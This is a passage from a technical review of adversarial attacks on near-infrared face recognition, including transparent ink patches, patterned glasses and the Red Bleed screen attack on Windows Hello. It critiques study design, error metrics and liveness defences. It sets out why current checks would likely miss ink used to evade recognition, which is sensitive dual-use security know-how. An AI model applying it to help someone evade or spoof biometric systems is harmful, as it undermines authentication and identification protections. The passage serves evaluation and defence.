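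Without this control, we can't tell how much of the 46% for random ink was due to the ink. If the models misidentified a bare moving face in 5% of frames, random ink would account for 41 points, but at 40% it would account for only 6. The benefit of the search, about 36 points on average, is less affected because both kinds of ink were tested on moving heads. But the total success rate of 82% may include many frames in which the model would have failed without ink.

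Optimised ink dodged recognition more often on real faces (82.45%) than on stored photographs (79.15%), which is another reason to want the control. Physical attacks usually work less well than digital ones, and head movement should weaken them further. There are exceptions, as Zimmer and colleagues also had more success with real infrared light on traffic signs than in simulation. The physical and digital tests of the ink used different people, so the 3-point difference is weak evidence by itself. Still, it is what one would expect if head movements caused some of the recognition failures that the paper counts as successful attacks.

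### How much 350 frames can show

At about ten frames per second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the ink works in one, it will probably work in the next, so a clip of 350 frames provides far less information than 350 separate trials.

The earlier glasses experiment shows how large this effect can be. Most pairs of glasses for impersonation worked either in all ten photographs or in very few. Because results varied so much between pairs, the standard error of the overall 77.77% success rate is about 9 percentage points, roughly what 21 independent photographs would give. Treating all 180 photographs as independent would understate the standard error as 3 points.

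The reliability of the ink results depends more on the number of people and separately painted faces than on the number of frames. Xie and colleagues do not state how many volunteers took part. If there was only one, the 47-point advantage over random ink on the LightCNN models could depend on that person's face or on one unrepresentative random layout. The advantage would be much more convincing if it recurred across ten people, each painted several times.

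The volunteers' movements may also have differed between conditions. If each percentage is a share of the frames in one clip, no single frame count between 340 and 360 can produce both the 90.91% for random ink and the 95.42% for optimised ink on ResNeSt. In that case, either the clips differed slightly in length or the software dropped some frames. A small difference in length is harmless, but with separate clips, a volunteer could have turned further in one than in another.

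The glasses were again much less successful than in the original study, where they dodged recognition by the same four models in 97.5% of photographs on average, 33 percentage points more than in the re-run. Two differences between the studies may explain this gap. The original photographs were nearly frontal, while the re-run used video of moving heads. Cohen and Sharif also computed each pattern from photographs of the volunteer in several poses, whereas Xie and colleagues mention using only a front-facing NIR image. If they used that image alone, their patterns were less well optimized for turned heads than the original ones.

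This wouldn't make the comparison entirely unfair, since the ink search as described doesn't prepare for turned heads either. But it does mean the 64.18% shouldn't replace the original figure as the best estimate of what the glasses can do. A direct test would film the same people wearing ink and glasses in turn, with the glasses made exactly as Cohen and Sharif made them.

### The reflection model's surprisingly large effect

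Xie and colleagues also tested optimised ink without the reflection model that predicts the ink's brightness. The attack's average success rate on real faces fell from about 82% to 44.70%, slightly below the rate for random ink.

Taken at face value, this means that the search adds nothing without the reflection model and nearly 38 points with it. The reflection model plausibly has some effect, but it would be odd if a search with the wrong grey were useless. It should still identify the parts of the face that the recognition model relies on, and darkening those parts should work better than darkening parts picked at random.

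The pseudocode raises a more serious problem. If the researchers followed it and applied the model only after the search, the volunteers would have worn the same kind of pattern in both conditions. The 38-point difference would have to come from something else, such as the painting, the movements or the volunteers. If those could change the result by 38 points, they could also explain the 36-point advantage over random ink and the 18-point advantage over glasses.

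More likely, the pseudocode is wrong and the model did guide the search, as the researchers write. In that case, the test supports the idea that a realistic grey matters, but it can't show that the formula is needed. A simpler approach would be to photograph the ink on skin, measure its grey once and use that value for every patch. Cohen and Sharif did much the same for their printer. If one measured grey worked as well, calculating angles and shine would be unnecessary.

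This test also has a small discrepancy. The complete method's result on ResNeSt is 94.86% here but 95.42% in the main physical results. The difference is about two frames out of 350 and doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Position without shape

Another test on stored photographs tried to measure how much the patches' positions and outlines each contributed to the attack. For the position-only condition, Xie and colleagues ran the full search, then replaced the patches with basic shapes in the same places.

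The search had chosen each position to suit a particular outline. For example, a patch that reached from the cheek towards the nose might be centred where a circle would cover nothing important. Replacing the outline afterwards also changes how much skin the ink covers. A drop in success could therefore come from the mismatch between old positions and new shapes, even if simple shapes would have worked well in positions chosen for them.

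A fair test of position would use circles from the start and search only for their centres and sizes. Four circles need 12 numbers (two coordinates and a radius each) instead of the 40 that describe the irregular patches, so the search might find good positions sooner. The published test can show that the finished outlines and positions work better together than the same positions with other shapes, but not how much an attacker gains from being able to draw irregular outlines.

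### Impersonation on a real face

The paper reports how often the attacker passed as the chosen target in stored photographs, but it gives no such success rate for painted faces. For those, it reports the drop in the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's true identity. On LightCNN, this probability fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a drop of 0.21, though the table lists it as 0.11.

A lower probability for the true identity measures dodging, but it doesn't show who the best match is, or even whether it is still the attacker. Suppose the probabilities of everyone in the gallery add up to 1. If the attacker has 0.38, the other people share 0.62. The target could have most of that and be the clear best match. But if the 0.62 is spread thinly over many people, the attacker is still the best match, and the attempt has failed even as dodging.

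In the digital tests, impersonation succeeded an average of 51.78% of the time on stored photographs. This suggests that impersonation with real ink is possible, but small errors can spoil impersonation more easily than dodging. The ink attack has been shown to avoid recognition, but impersonation with ink remains undemonstrated until someone counts the frames in which a painted attacker passes as the target.

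### Whether people notice the ink

Xie and colleagues call the attack human-imperceptible in the paper's title, but they do not report asking anyone to look for the ink. The ink's transparency makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because a clear film can still reflect light, leave a visible edge or change the texture of the skin. People also look at faces more closely than at most other things.

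An observer study would be easy to run. Participants could see pairs of faces, one with ink and one without, and say which was inked. Being right about half the time would be no better than guessing. Results would probably depend on distance and lighting, so the study would need to include both a conversation at arm's length in bright light and a glance across a corridor. Sharif and colleagues surveyed people about their glasses designs, which shows that researchers can test such attacks on the people they are meant to deceive.

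The main limitation the researchers discuss is that they tested the ink only at 850 nm. Patches that look dark to one camera could look much lighter to a camera whose lamps emit a different wavelength. The patches would then have less effect, and the positions the search found for them might no longer be the best. Without measurements at other wavelengths, the 82% applies only to cameras whose lamps are close to 850 nm.

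### No known replication

Searches of preprints, the web and the news up to 4 December 2026 found no replication or follow-up of the ink experiments, but they did not cover citation indexes, which might list one. For now, every success rate for the ink comes from the group that developed it.

The closest later work in the near infrared is the attack by Zimmer and colleagues from September 2025. They report that it needs up to 65% fewer queries than existing approaches. However, the attack shines light on flat traffic signs, so its results can't confirm what an absorbing film does on skin.

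Physical attacks on face recognition have continued with other methods. *Ghost Attack* (October 2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a theatre illusion in which the audience sees an image reflected in a sheet of glass. The attacker places the reflection between the face and the camera and needs no scores or other information from the model. The paper reports a high success rate against five open-source recognition models and introduces a set of test images covering 100 people. Because the attack uses no ink, the paper does not answer the questions about volunteers, head movements and visibility that were still open in April 2025.

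## How robustness is measured, and what the measurements leave out

The success rates of the glasses and the ink are hard to compare, partly because they were measured in different units, and an attack's success rate can depend on the unit. Cohen and Sharif counted photographs, Xie and colleagues counted video frames, and laboratories that certify face recognition products count complete attempts to get past a system.

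### People, attempts, images and frames

Against the defended model, LightCNN-Rob, the printed glasses achieved impersonation in 11 of 30 photographs (36.66%). Two of the three attackers (67%) succeeded at least once, but only one (33%) succeeded more than once. The success rate therefore depends on whether it counts photographs or attackers, and on how many successes an attacker needs to be counted.

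Whether an attack's per-frame success rate is high enough depends on how a system uses its images. Optimised ink misled LightCNN-DVG in 80.05% of about 350 frames, so the model still recognised the volunteer in about 70 frames, an average of two per second. A watchlist camera that raises an alarm after one correct match would have caught the volunteer. But an impersonator needs only one match if a door terminal keeps taking pictures until it finds one, so an attack that works in only 5% of frames may open the door within seconds.

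Certification tests avoid this problem by counting decisions. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, uses the "transaction" as the unit in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A transaction can include several attempts and ends when the system accepts or rejects the person, normally within 30 seconds. For remote identity checks, each type of attack may succeed in at most 7% of transactions, and the system must stop a user after five.

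If each of the five transactions independently had a 7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of getting in at least once. But if the attack always works for 7% of attackers and never for the rest, trying five times is no better than trying once. The rate per transaction is 7% in both cases, so a test should also report how many different attackers got in.

### Naming a face and checking a claim

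Top-1 identification always returns an identity. In verification, a person first claims an identity, for instance with a card, and the system compares their face only with the record for that identity. It accepts the claim if the similarity reaches a threshold.

Dodging usually doesn't help an attacker in verification. In the invented example from the first section, Anna's dodging attack left her with a similarity of 0.33 to herself and 0.36 to Ben, so top-1 identification would name her as Ben. But both scores are below 0.50, so a door with that threshold would refuse her as Anna, and also as Ben if she had borrowed his card. Refusal helps an attacker in special cases, such as when somebody is forcing him to unlock his own phone.

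The threshold also determines whether an attack changes the decision. On painted faces, LightCNN-Rob gave the true identity a probability of 0.55 before a dodging attack with ink and 0.36 after it. At a threshold of 0.50, the system would accept the person without the ink and refuse them with it. At 0.60 it would refuse them either way, and at 0.30 it would accept them either way.

Testers measure the false accept rate with people who make no effort to look like anyone else. As the FIDO Alliance notes, even a low rate therefore provides no information about whether a threshold withstands a dedicated attack.

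### The standard error rates

Laboratories have a shared vocabulary for these outcomes in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 30107-3. In its terms, an impostor wants to match somebody else's record, and a concealer wants to avoid matching his own. For a complete system, the standard has four main rates:

| Task | Attacker | Result that the rate counts | Name of the rate |
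|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Impostor | The system accepts | Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) |
| Verification | Concealer | The system rejects | Concealer attack presentation reject rate (CAPRR) |
| Identification | Impostor | The target is among the identities returned | Impostor attack presentation identification rate (IAPIR) |
| Identification | Concealer | The attacker is not among the identities returned | Concealer attack presentation non-identification rate (CAPNIR) |

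In the NIR studies, the attack success rate (ASR) for dodging is closest to the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate (CAPNIR), and the ASR for impersonation is closest to the impostor attack presentation identification rate (IAPIR). Both comparisons are for a system that returns a single name, but many identification systems return a list of candidates. An attacker who drops to second place has dodged top-1 identification but would still appear on a list of ten that an operator checks.

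Both identification rates have an alternative definition for some uses. For someone trying to avoid recognition, it counts an attack as successful only if the system returns no name, since a match to anyone on a blocklist could bring an operator over. Top-1 identification always returns a name, so every dodging attack on it would score 0% under this definition.

Two further rates apply only to presentation attack detection (PAD). The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that PAD wrongly treats as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that PAD wrongly treats as attacks.

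The tests of glasses and ink used recognition models without PAD, so their success rates don't account for PAD errors. An impersonator has to get past both PAD and recognition. If PAD missed 10% of attacks with printed glasses, independently of the recognition result, the 77.77% success rate for impersonation would become an IAPIR of about 8% for a system that returns only the best match. In verification, a system can reach an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everybody. ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore adds the IAPAR to the false reject rate to get a relative rate, which would be 100% for such a system.

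ISO/IEC requires separate rates for each "species" of attack, meaning each way of making the artefact, because averages can mislead. In its example, one system detects 90% of attacks but misses every attack of one species, while another detects 85% of every species. The first is less secure despite its better average, because an attacker who discovers the missed species can use it every time. Averages over recognition models have the same problem. The 64.18% average that Xie and colleagues report for glasses includes 100% on ResNeSt and 22.54% on LightCNN-DVG.

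ISO/IEC also warns that a rate above zero shows only that an attack can work. Testers with different levels of skill could get different rates with the same kind of artefact, so rates from two laboratories are not necessarily comparable.

### Thirty photographs or three attackers

Three attackers wearing printed glasses attempted impersonation against LightCNN-DVG with a gallery of 100 people. Two succeeded in all ten of their photographs and one in none, so the success rate was 20 out of 30, or 66.66%. The uncertainty of this figure depends on whether the sample is 30 photographs or three attackers.

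An exact 95% confidence interval includes every true success rate at which there is at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. For 20 successes in 30 independent photographs, the interval runs from about 47% to 83%.

But the photographs of each attacker all had the same outcome, so nine of every ten added almost nothing. If the attackers are the sample, the result is two successes out of three. For a true rate *p*, the limits are the solutions of

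lower limit: 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.025

upper limit: 1 − *p*³ = 0.025

The first expression is the probability of at least two successes and the second is the probability of at most two. The solutions are about 9% and 99%, so the experiment shows that the attack can work but hardly narrows the estimate of how often it would work for other people. Even this interval assumes that the three volunteers and their targets are a random sample of the people of interest.

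Testing twenty attackers with one photograph each would be more informative, even with ten fewer photographs. If 13 attackers succeeded, the interval would run from about 41% to 85%.

Counting neighbouring video frames as separate observations overstates the sample size in the same way. If the 350 frames behind the 80.05% for LightCNN-DVG were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 75% to 84%. But if the outcome changes only when the head moves to a new pose, about every three and a half seconds, the 35-second clip contains ten independent observations. Eight successes out of ten give an interval of 44% to 97%, and that interval applies only to the same volunteer with the same painted pattern. If only one person performed the test, one success is compatible with any true success rate across people above 2.5%.

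Commercial tests also make many measurements on few people. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the laboratory's second-level check of a complete system used 300 attack presentations from six people. If no attack succeeded, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the attack success rate would be 1.2% if all 300 presentations counted as independent, but 46% if only the six people did.

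The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* describes its face programme as at least 10,000 tests, but the required number of people is 25 or 100 for measuring ordinary errors and 15 for measuring attacks. Small groups are understandable because each artefact takes time to make. The remedy is to publish each person's result, as Cohen and Sharif did, so that readers can choose the right sample.

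### Conditions that can change the result

A narrow interval still applies only to the conditions of the test. For an attack with a material on the face, at least eight conditions could matter:

| Condition | Why the result could change |
|---|---|
| Pose | Turning the head hides or foreshortens patches and changes their shine |
| Distance | The face covers fewer pixels and receives less light from the camera's lamps |
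| Ambient light | Sunlight and some lamps add infrared that the camera doesn't control |
| Wavelength | A material that looks dark at 850 nm may look lighter at 810 nm |
| Camera | Filters, exposure and resolution differ |
| Skin tone | The contrast between treated and bare skin may differ, in NIR and in visible light |
| Wear over time | Sweat, touch and drying may alter a coating |
| Recognition model | The attack may exploit a weakness of one network |

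Cohen and Sharif took their photographs in one dark room with the blinds closed, which they acknowledge limits how far their results apply. The traffic-sign tests show that an infrared attack can weaken quickly when lighting or distance changes.

An average success rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose an attack works in 95% of frontal frames and 30% of frames with the head turned. The overall rate is 82% if the volunteer faces the camera for 80% of the video, but 62.5% if he faces it for half. Xie and colleagues' breakdown of results by pose is therefore useful. When they optimised the ink without their reflection model, success fell by more than 90% for faces turned up or to the right.

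Skin tone affects both how dark a treated patch looks to the camera and how visible it is to people. Cohen and Sharif give the age range and sex of their attackers but not their skin tones. The FIDO Alliance offers an optional comparison of three skin-tone groups with at least 50 people in each, but it covers only how often the system wrongly rejects genuine users. Testers can assign people to groups using the ten-shade Monk scale, which Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias* calls the industry standard.

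An artefact can change after it is made. ISO/IEC lists age, thickness, moisture and temperature among the properties of fake fingerprints that can strongly affect detection. A test of a coating on skin should therefore repeat the measurements after several hours of normal wear.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical, since eight conditions with three settings each would give 6,561 combinations. Starting from one standard setting and changing one condition at a time would take 17 tests, but would miss effects that appear only when two conditions change together. Researchers should therefore add a few likely combinations, such as a turned head in sunlight.

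### What to compare an attack with

The ink tests lack the most basic control, which is the same person making the same movements without treatment. Yong and colleagues had an untreated person stand beside the attacker in their tests on a thermal detector, which shows that the detector was working. For face recognition, a second person is a poor substitute because a model may recognise one person more reliably than another.

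The ink results for ResNeSt show why this control is necessary. When Xie and colleagues put patches at random positions on stored photographs and optimised only their shapes, the patches misled ResNeSt 4% of the time. Random ink on real faces misled it in 90.91% of frames. The people, the camera and the amount of ink may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that something other than dark patches, perhaps the head movements, caused many of the failures.

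The second control is a random treatment, which should cover the same area with the same material as the optimised pattern. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of position with the effect of quantity. Each volunteer also needs several random layouts, because a single one may be unusually good or bad by chance. A screen could show every volunteer the same timed sequence of poses to keep movements equal.

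A fair comparison also requires attacks to have equal access to the model, which the ink and the glasses did not have. A graph of success against the number of queries would show whether one method succeeds more often at every query budget or only at a large one. Physical attempts need to be counted in the same way, because an attacker who may adjust a pattern until it works will appear more successful than one who has to use the first version.

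### Testing whether people can see it

An attack's success rate against an NIR model doesn't measure whether people can see the treatment. Observer studies like the one suggested for the ink can test this, and they are more reliable when the faces appear in random order and the person running the session doesn't know which one is treated.

A score of 50%, the rate expected from guessing, doesn't prove that the treatment is invisible. After 50 correct answers in 100 independent trials, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 40% to 60%. A true rate of 60% would mean that observers see the treatment in 20% of trials and guess correctly in half of the rest. With 200 correct answers in 400 trials, the upper limit falls to 55%, which still allows for seeing it in 10% of trials. Like neighbouring video frames, repeated answers from one observer or about one painted face are not independent.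 The study should also include a few plainly visible patches to check that observers are paying attention.

Observers who search for a treatment are more likely to find it than passers-by are. Another test could have people talk briefly to a treated or an untreated person and then ask whether they noticed anything unusual. Each participant can take part only once, because the question reveals the test's purpose. If 12% of participants report something odd about a treated face and 11% about an untreated one, the treatment has made little difference.

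Instruments can measure the colour difference between treated and bare skin. The CIELAB system describes a colour by its lightness *L*\* and two values, *a*\* (green to red) and *b*\* (blue to yellow). The simplest measure of difference is

Δ*E* = √((Δ*L*\*)² + (Δ*a*\*)² + (Δ*b*\*)²)

People comparing two flat patches side by side can typically just see a difference of about 1 to 2. Lightness follows from the share of visible light *Y* that a surface reflects:

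*L*\* = 116 × *Y*^(1/3) − 16

The hypothetical film in the first section, which made skin 6% darker in visible light, would lower *L*\* by about 1.7 on skin that reflects 35% of visible light and by about 1.1 on skin that reflects 10%. Both changes are close to the limit of what people can see, so a film that lets through 97% of visible light may still be noticeable. Shine would affect the darker skin more. An extra reflection of half a percentage point would raise *L*\* by 0.9 on the darker skin and 0.4 on the lighter skin.

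Colour measurements miss edges, texture and glints, so they can help researchers choose what to show observers but can't replace the observers.

A photograph is weaker evidence than either method. It records a face from one angle and distance, at one exposure and in one kind of light, and compression can smooth away faint edges. Xie and colleagues support their claim of imperceptibility with visible-light photographs in which boxes mark the inked areas. The ink is hard to see in those pictures, but a person across a table might still notice it.

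### Measures from infrared object detection

For attacks on infrared object detection, Yong and colleagues proposed a stricter set of measures in 2026. Their own attack hides a person from a thermal detector and succeeds when the detector's confidence stays below a threshold. The lower the threshold, the harder this is. They filmed a person with their patch walking towards the camera and reported these success rates:

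| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

A researcher could report this patch's success rate as 4% or 100%, depending on which cell they chose to publish. Yong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting attack success rate against every possible threshold.

This carries over well to face verification. A low threshold again makes dodging harder for the attacker, who has to push his similarity to himself below it, while a high threshold makes impersonation harder. A certification laboratory needs only one point on the curve, because the FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to fix one threshold for both ordinary errors and attacks. Otherwise a vendor could use a strict threshold against attackers and a lenient one for genuine users.

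The second measure Yong and colleagues use is the drop in average precision (AP). Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real people that it detects. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Yong and colleagues include low-confidence detections, which earlier studies often left out. In digital tests, their attack lowered AP from 1.0 to 0.91 on one detector but to 0.21 on another.

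AP cannot be used directly for face recognition, which compares identities instead of searching a scene for objects, but the reason for using it still applies. AP depends on the order of the scores, so lowering every confidence score equally would leave it unchanged. Similarly, if an attack lowered a face's similarity to everyone in the gallery by 0.2, top-1 identification would still return the right person, but a verification system might reject them. A face recognition study should therefore report both how the ranking changes and how success varies with the threshold.

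Yong and colleagues also report the patch's area as a share of the box around the person, which averaged 11.67% in their main digital test. For faces, the equivalent is the share of the face the material covers, and giving its area in square centimetres as well would help readers judge how visible it is. They selected about 120 pedestrians whom the detector had detected most confidently, so the detector made no errors before the attack. A face study can also leave out images the model already gets wrong, but it should state how many it removed and test people whom the model recognises less confidently.

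## Liveness checks, deployed systems and defences, 2025 to 2026

The glasses and ink experiments tested recognition models on their own. Commercial products add other checks, and an attacker has to pass all of them. Microsoft has published descriptions of these checks for Windows Hello, the face sign-in built into Windows, and Apple has done the same for Face ID, which unlocks iPhones and iPads.

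### What Windows Hello and Face ID add to the model

According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, written for Windows 10, the software finds the face and its landmarks and checks that the head points within 15 degrees of the device. It then builds a representation of the face from light and dark differences around the landmarks and compares it with those of the enrolled users. The match must cross a threshold, which rises when several people share a device because each additional user gives a stranger another chance to match.

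Microsoft puts the chance that Windows Hello accepts a random stranger (the false accept rate) below 1 in 100,000, and the chance that it accepts the right user above 95%. Its *Windows Hello biometric requirements* sets the same two rates for face cameras. The document also requires anti-spoofing measures for fingerprint readers but lists none for faces. By Microsoft's formula, verifying the false accept rate with 96% confidence takes 2.5 million comparisons, which requires about 2,237 samples.

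Face ID also measures the shape of the face. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, it first checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. The camera then projects thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map and takes a flat infrared image. It captures the images and depth maps in a random order and projects a pattern specific to the device, which should make an old recording harder to reuse. Apple trained a separate neural network to spot fakes.

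Dot projectors usually measure depth by triangulation. The projector and camera sit a small distance *b* apart, so a dot's position in the image depends on the distance *Z* to the surface it lands on:

shift in pixels = *f* × *b* / *Z*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels. With invented values of 600 pixels for *f* and 30 millimetres for *b*, a dot shifts by 60 pixels on a nose 300 millimetres away and by 54.5 pixels on a cheek 330 millimetres away. On a flat photograph facing the camera, both dots would shift equally.

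Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock a device with Face ID below 1 in 1,000,000, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the user has enrolled two appearances. Apple warns in *About Face ID advanced technology* that the chance is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. After five failed attempts, the device asks for a passcode.

This limit rules out running the ink search on the phone, even if the phone returned scores. The search takes up to 8,040 queries, so the attacker could have to enter the passcode about 1,600 times.

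On real faces, Xie and colleagues demonstrated only dodging, which would leave either device locked. Their results therefore matter more for cameras that search for wanted people, which may have none of these checks.

### Prints, screens and masks in near infrared

In its Windows 10 description, Microsoft says infrared helps resist spoofing because photographs and LCD screens don't show an infrared image. George and Marcel tested how far such assumptions hold for cross-spectral matching. They used WMCA, a collection of 1,941 short videos of genuine and fake faces, covering 72 identities. The fakes in their test were prints, tablet videos and masks, all meant to impersonate somebody.

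They enrolled people with colour images and presented either colour or NIR probes. They set the threshold on one group of people, using only genuine faces, and tested the attacks on another group. Two of the three systems, SSMB and DIU, were research models that adapt a network trained on colour faces to work across both colour and NIR, and the third was a commercial product. The research models made no errors on genuine faces in the group used to set the threshold.

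The table gives the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR), the share of fakes that the system matched to the intended victim. The rate doesn't include a liveness check.

| Fakes and type of probe | SSMB | DIU | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fakes, colour | 84.55% | 85.83% | 80.10% |
| All fakes, NIR | 15.77% | 32.37% | 22.60% |
| Masks, colour | 66.67% | 64.02% | 50.40% |
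| Masks, NIR | 15.17% | 58.91% | 33.00% |
| Laser-printed photographs, colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Laser-printed photographs, NIR | 96.97% | 100% | 100% |

NIR probes greatly reduced the overall rate, mainly because tablet screens and inkjet prints show little or no face in that band. But an attacker can avoid this problem by using a laser printer, so the average reflects the mix of fakes in the collection more than the risk. For masks, the benefit of NIR ranged from 51 percentage points on SSMB to 5 on DIU, so the benefit depends on the network as well as the light.

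George and Marcel attribute the success of laser prints to their strong reflection in near infrared. More precisely, the face remains visible to the camera because of contrast within the print, where black toner usually absorbs near infrared and paper reflects it. The ink attack uses the same kind of contrast between an absorbing material and a paler surface.

### The price of a liveness check

The commercial product included presentation attack detection (PAD), which George and Marcel tested separately on the same group of people. For fakes, the next table gives the percentage that PAD mistook for genuine faces.

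| Presentation | Colour | NIR |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-printed photographs | 21.8% | 98.2% |
| Other prints | 37.7% | 0% |
| Videos on a screen | 26.9% | 0% |
| Flexible masks | 39.0% | 81.9% |
| Rigid masks | 39.6% | 56.0% |
| Paper masks | 24.4% | 35.6% |
| Genuine faces that PAD rejected | 32.1% | 29.8% |

In NIR, PAD detected every screen and ordinary print, which recognition already resisted fairly well. It missed almost all laser prints, which recognition always accepted. If both parts of the product ran on the same images, about 98% of the laser prints would pass the complete system.

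PAD protected poorly and also rejected many genuine people. At a gate used by 1,000 genuine people a day, it would reject 298. If errors were independent, allowing a second attempt would reduce that to about 89, but it would also raise the share of paper masks that pass PAD at least once from 35.6% to 58.5%.

George and Marcel set the PAD threshold where the overall error rates for fakes and genuine faces were equal. A supplier could choose a setting with fewer false alarms, but it would miss more fakes. George and Marcel chose the threshold using the same data on which they measured the errors, because no other part of their data contained fakes. Choosing a threshold on the test data tends to make a detector look better than it is. InsightFace's *July 2026 Face Detection Papers* (2026), a digest of recent research, reports that the average error of another detector, CPG-PAD, rose from 2.08%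 to 2.28% when its developers used separate data to set the threshold.

The results cover only one product, so they can't be generalised to every NIR liveness check. But they show that a supplier's liveness check may not work in NIR even if its face recognition supports it.

### Red Bleed

Laser prints don't move, so a system could detect them by checking for movement. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) tested whether video could also pass. They modified a liquid crystal display for less than 400 US dollars to show near-infrared video, and used it to attack Windows Hello on camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo. Windows Hello was in its default mode, which relied on the NIR camera alone.

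The researchers recorded NIR videos of 22 volunteers enrolled in the system and played them to the camera. They reported a 100% success rate and found all three suppliers' modules vulnerable. If the volunteers were a random sample of users, 22 successes out of 22 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 100% for the share of users on whom the attack works.

An attacker may find it hard to record someone in near infrared (NIR) unnoticed, so Hu and colleagues also trained a network to convert ordinary colour video to NIR. It still needed some matched NIR and colour photographs of the victim. With nine pairs, the converted videos unlocked the HP module in 430 of 440 attempts (97.73%), with 20 attempts for each volunteer. The paper's introduction gives 97.93%, which appears to be a misprint. All ten failures involved one white American volunteer, perhaps because almost everyone in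 the training images was from Asia.

With a single pair of photographs, the success rate was 61.25%. No whole number of successes out of 440 gives this percentage, so that test must have used a different number of attempts. Even this weaker version would probably succeed against a system that allowed several attempts. Five independent attempts would include at least one success about 99% of the time, although repeated attempts on the same face are unlikely to be independent. Hu and colleagues also report that Windows Hello raises its threshold after each failure.

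The attacker needs physical access to the device and some NIR footage or photographs of the victim, so a picture from social media isn't enough. Under those conditions, the experiment shows that a moving face in an NIR image doesn't prove that a live person is present. Screen attacks failed in George and Marcel's NIR tests because ordinary tablets emit almost no near infrared, so those results don't apply to a display built to emit it.

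Red Bleed failed when Hu and colleagues turned on "enhanced anti-spoofing", an option that makes Windows Hello also use the colour camera. They also expect a depth sensor, such as the one in Face ID, to defeat the flat display, but they do not report testing one.

### Microsoft's new camera requirement

Hu and colleagues notified Microsoft and the three computer makers on 25 September 2024, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in January 2025. The researchers say Microsoft also reproduced their results independently. Microsoft's advisory of 8 April, *MSRC_CVE-2025-26644* (2025), credits the three researchers and rates the vulnerability "Important". Microsoft knew of no real attacks at that time and considered exploitation less likely.

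In its notes for the same day's security update to Windows 11 version 24H2, Microsoft states that face recognition now "requires color cameras to see a visible face when signing in" and cites the advisory by number. Microsoft's *April 8, 2025—KB5055528 (OS Builds 22621.5189 and 22631.5189)* (2025) contains the same notice for versions 22H2 and 23H2.

Before the update, users got this kind of protection only with enhanced anti-spoofing. According to the policy text in *Configure enhanced anti-spoofing*, a guide from the security company Tenable, Windows required the option only if an administrator turned it on, and never on unmanaged devices.

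The change makes Windows Hello less convenient. Microsoft acknowledges that sign-in may fail in low light or with a covered lens and calls this "a design change for enhanced security". The German technology news site heise online reported in *Windows* that people noticed they had to light up their faces, type a PIN or use a fingerprint instead. It also relayed online reports that disabling the colour camera restores sign-in in the dark. If this still works, users who do it probably lose the protection against Red Bleed. Face ID avoids this trade-off because it gets its second kind of evidence from infrared dots, so it can work in total darkness.

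Red Bleed shows the camera an ordinary picture of the enrolled person. The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644*, includes Microsoft's description of "inadequate detection or handling of adversarial input perturbations". Although this wording would fit the patterned glasses or the ink, the record is no evidence that either of those attacks works on Windows Hello.

### What these checks would make of ink

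George and Marcel and the Red Bleed team presented fakes of somebody else's face. But a person wearing ink presents their own live face with some areas darkened, so there may be no sign of a fake for a liveness check to detect.

| Check | Fake face | Transparent ink on a live face |
|---|---|---|
| Movement or attention | A video can show open, moving eyes | The wearer's own eyes respond |
| Depth | A print or screen is flat, but a mask has depth | The film is too thin to change the face's shape |
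| A visible face in the colour camera | A display that shows only near infrared fails | The face looks normal |
| The same marks in both bands | The two images may differ in many places | Dark patches appear only in NIR |

Microsoft's new requirement falls in the third row. As the company describes it, the check confirms that a visible face is present but does not compare the face's markings with those in the NIR image, so there is no reason to expect it to stop transparent ink.

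More demanding liveness tests have the same limitation. InsightFace describes a proposal by Kably in which the user watches a target that moves and changes brightness while the system measures gaze and pupil size. In a simulation without human subjects, the test distinguished real eyes from generated ones well when the generator responded with a delay, but no better than chance when it didn't. A person wearing ink would pass such a test because his eyes are real.

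Depth may still help against impersonation with ink if the system compares the shape of the face as well as its NIR image, because the ink barely changes that shape. If the ink absorbs light at the projector's wavelength, the dots projected onto it may also become too faint to read, leaving holes in the depth map. Whether either effect would stop an attack depends on how the system weighs depth against the flat image, which Apple's security guide doesn't specify.

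George and Marcel suggest that reflective or absorbing inks may make it much easier to hide an identity than to impersonate someone, but they tested only impersonation. The 98.2% error rate for laser prints therefore can't be applied to ink, and PAD could do better or worse with dark patches on real skin.

Microsoft advises users in *Why didn't Windows Hello facial recognition recognize me?* that some unusual kinds of makeup are visible to infrared and make recognition harder. This supports the basic mechanism of the ink attack. It also means that innocent people sometimes have NIR-visible marks on their faces, which any defence against ink would have to tolerate.

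### Comparing the visible and infrared images

The most direct defence against transparent ink is to look for a mark in the NIR image that is missing from a colour image taken at the same moment. The system could divide the NIR brightness of each small area by its visible brightness and look for unusually low ratios. All values in the next table are invented.

| Area of skin | Visible brightness | NIR brightness | NIR ÷ visible |
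|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cheek | 120 | 150 | 1.25 |
| Cheek with transparent ink | 115 | 60 | 0.52 |
| Freckle | 80 | 140 | 1.75 |
| Cheek in the shadow of a window frame | 60 | 150 | 2.50 |
| Cheek under a bright desk lamp | 240 | 150 | 0.63 |

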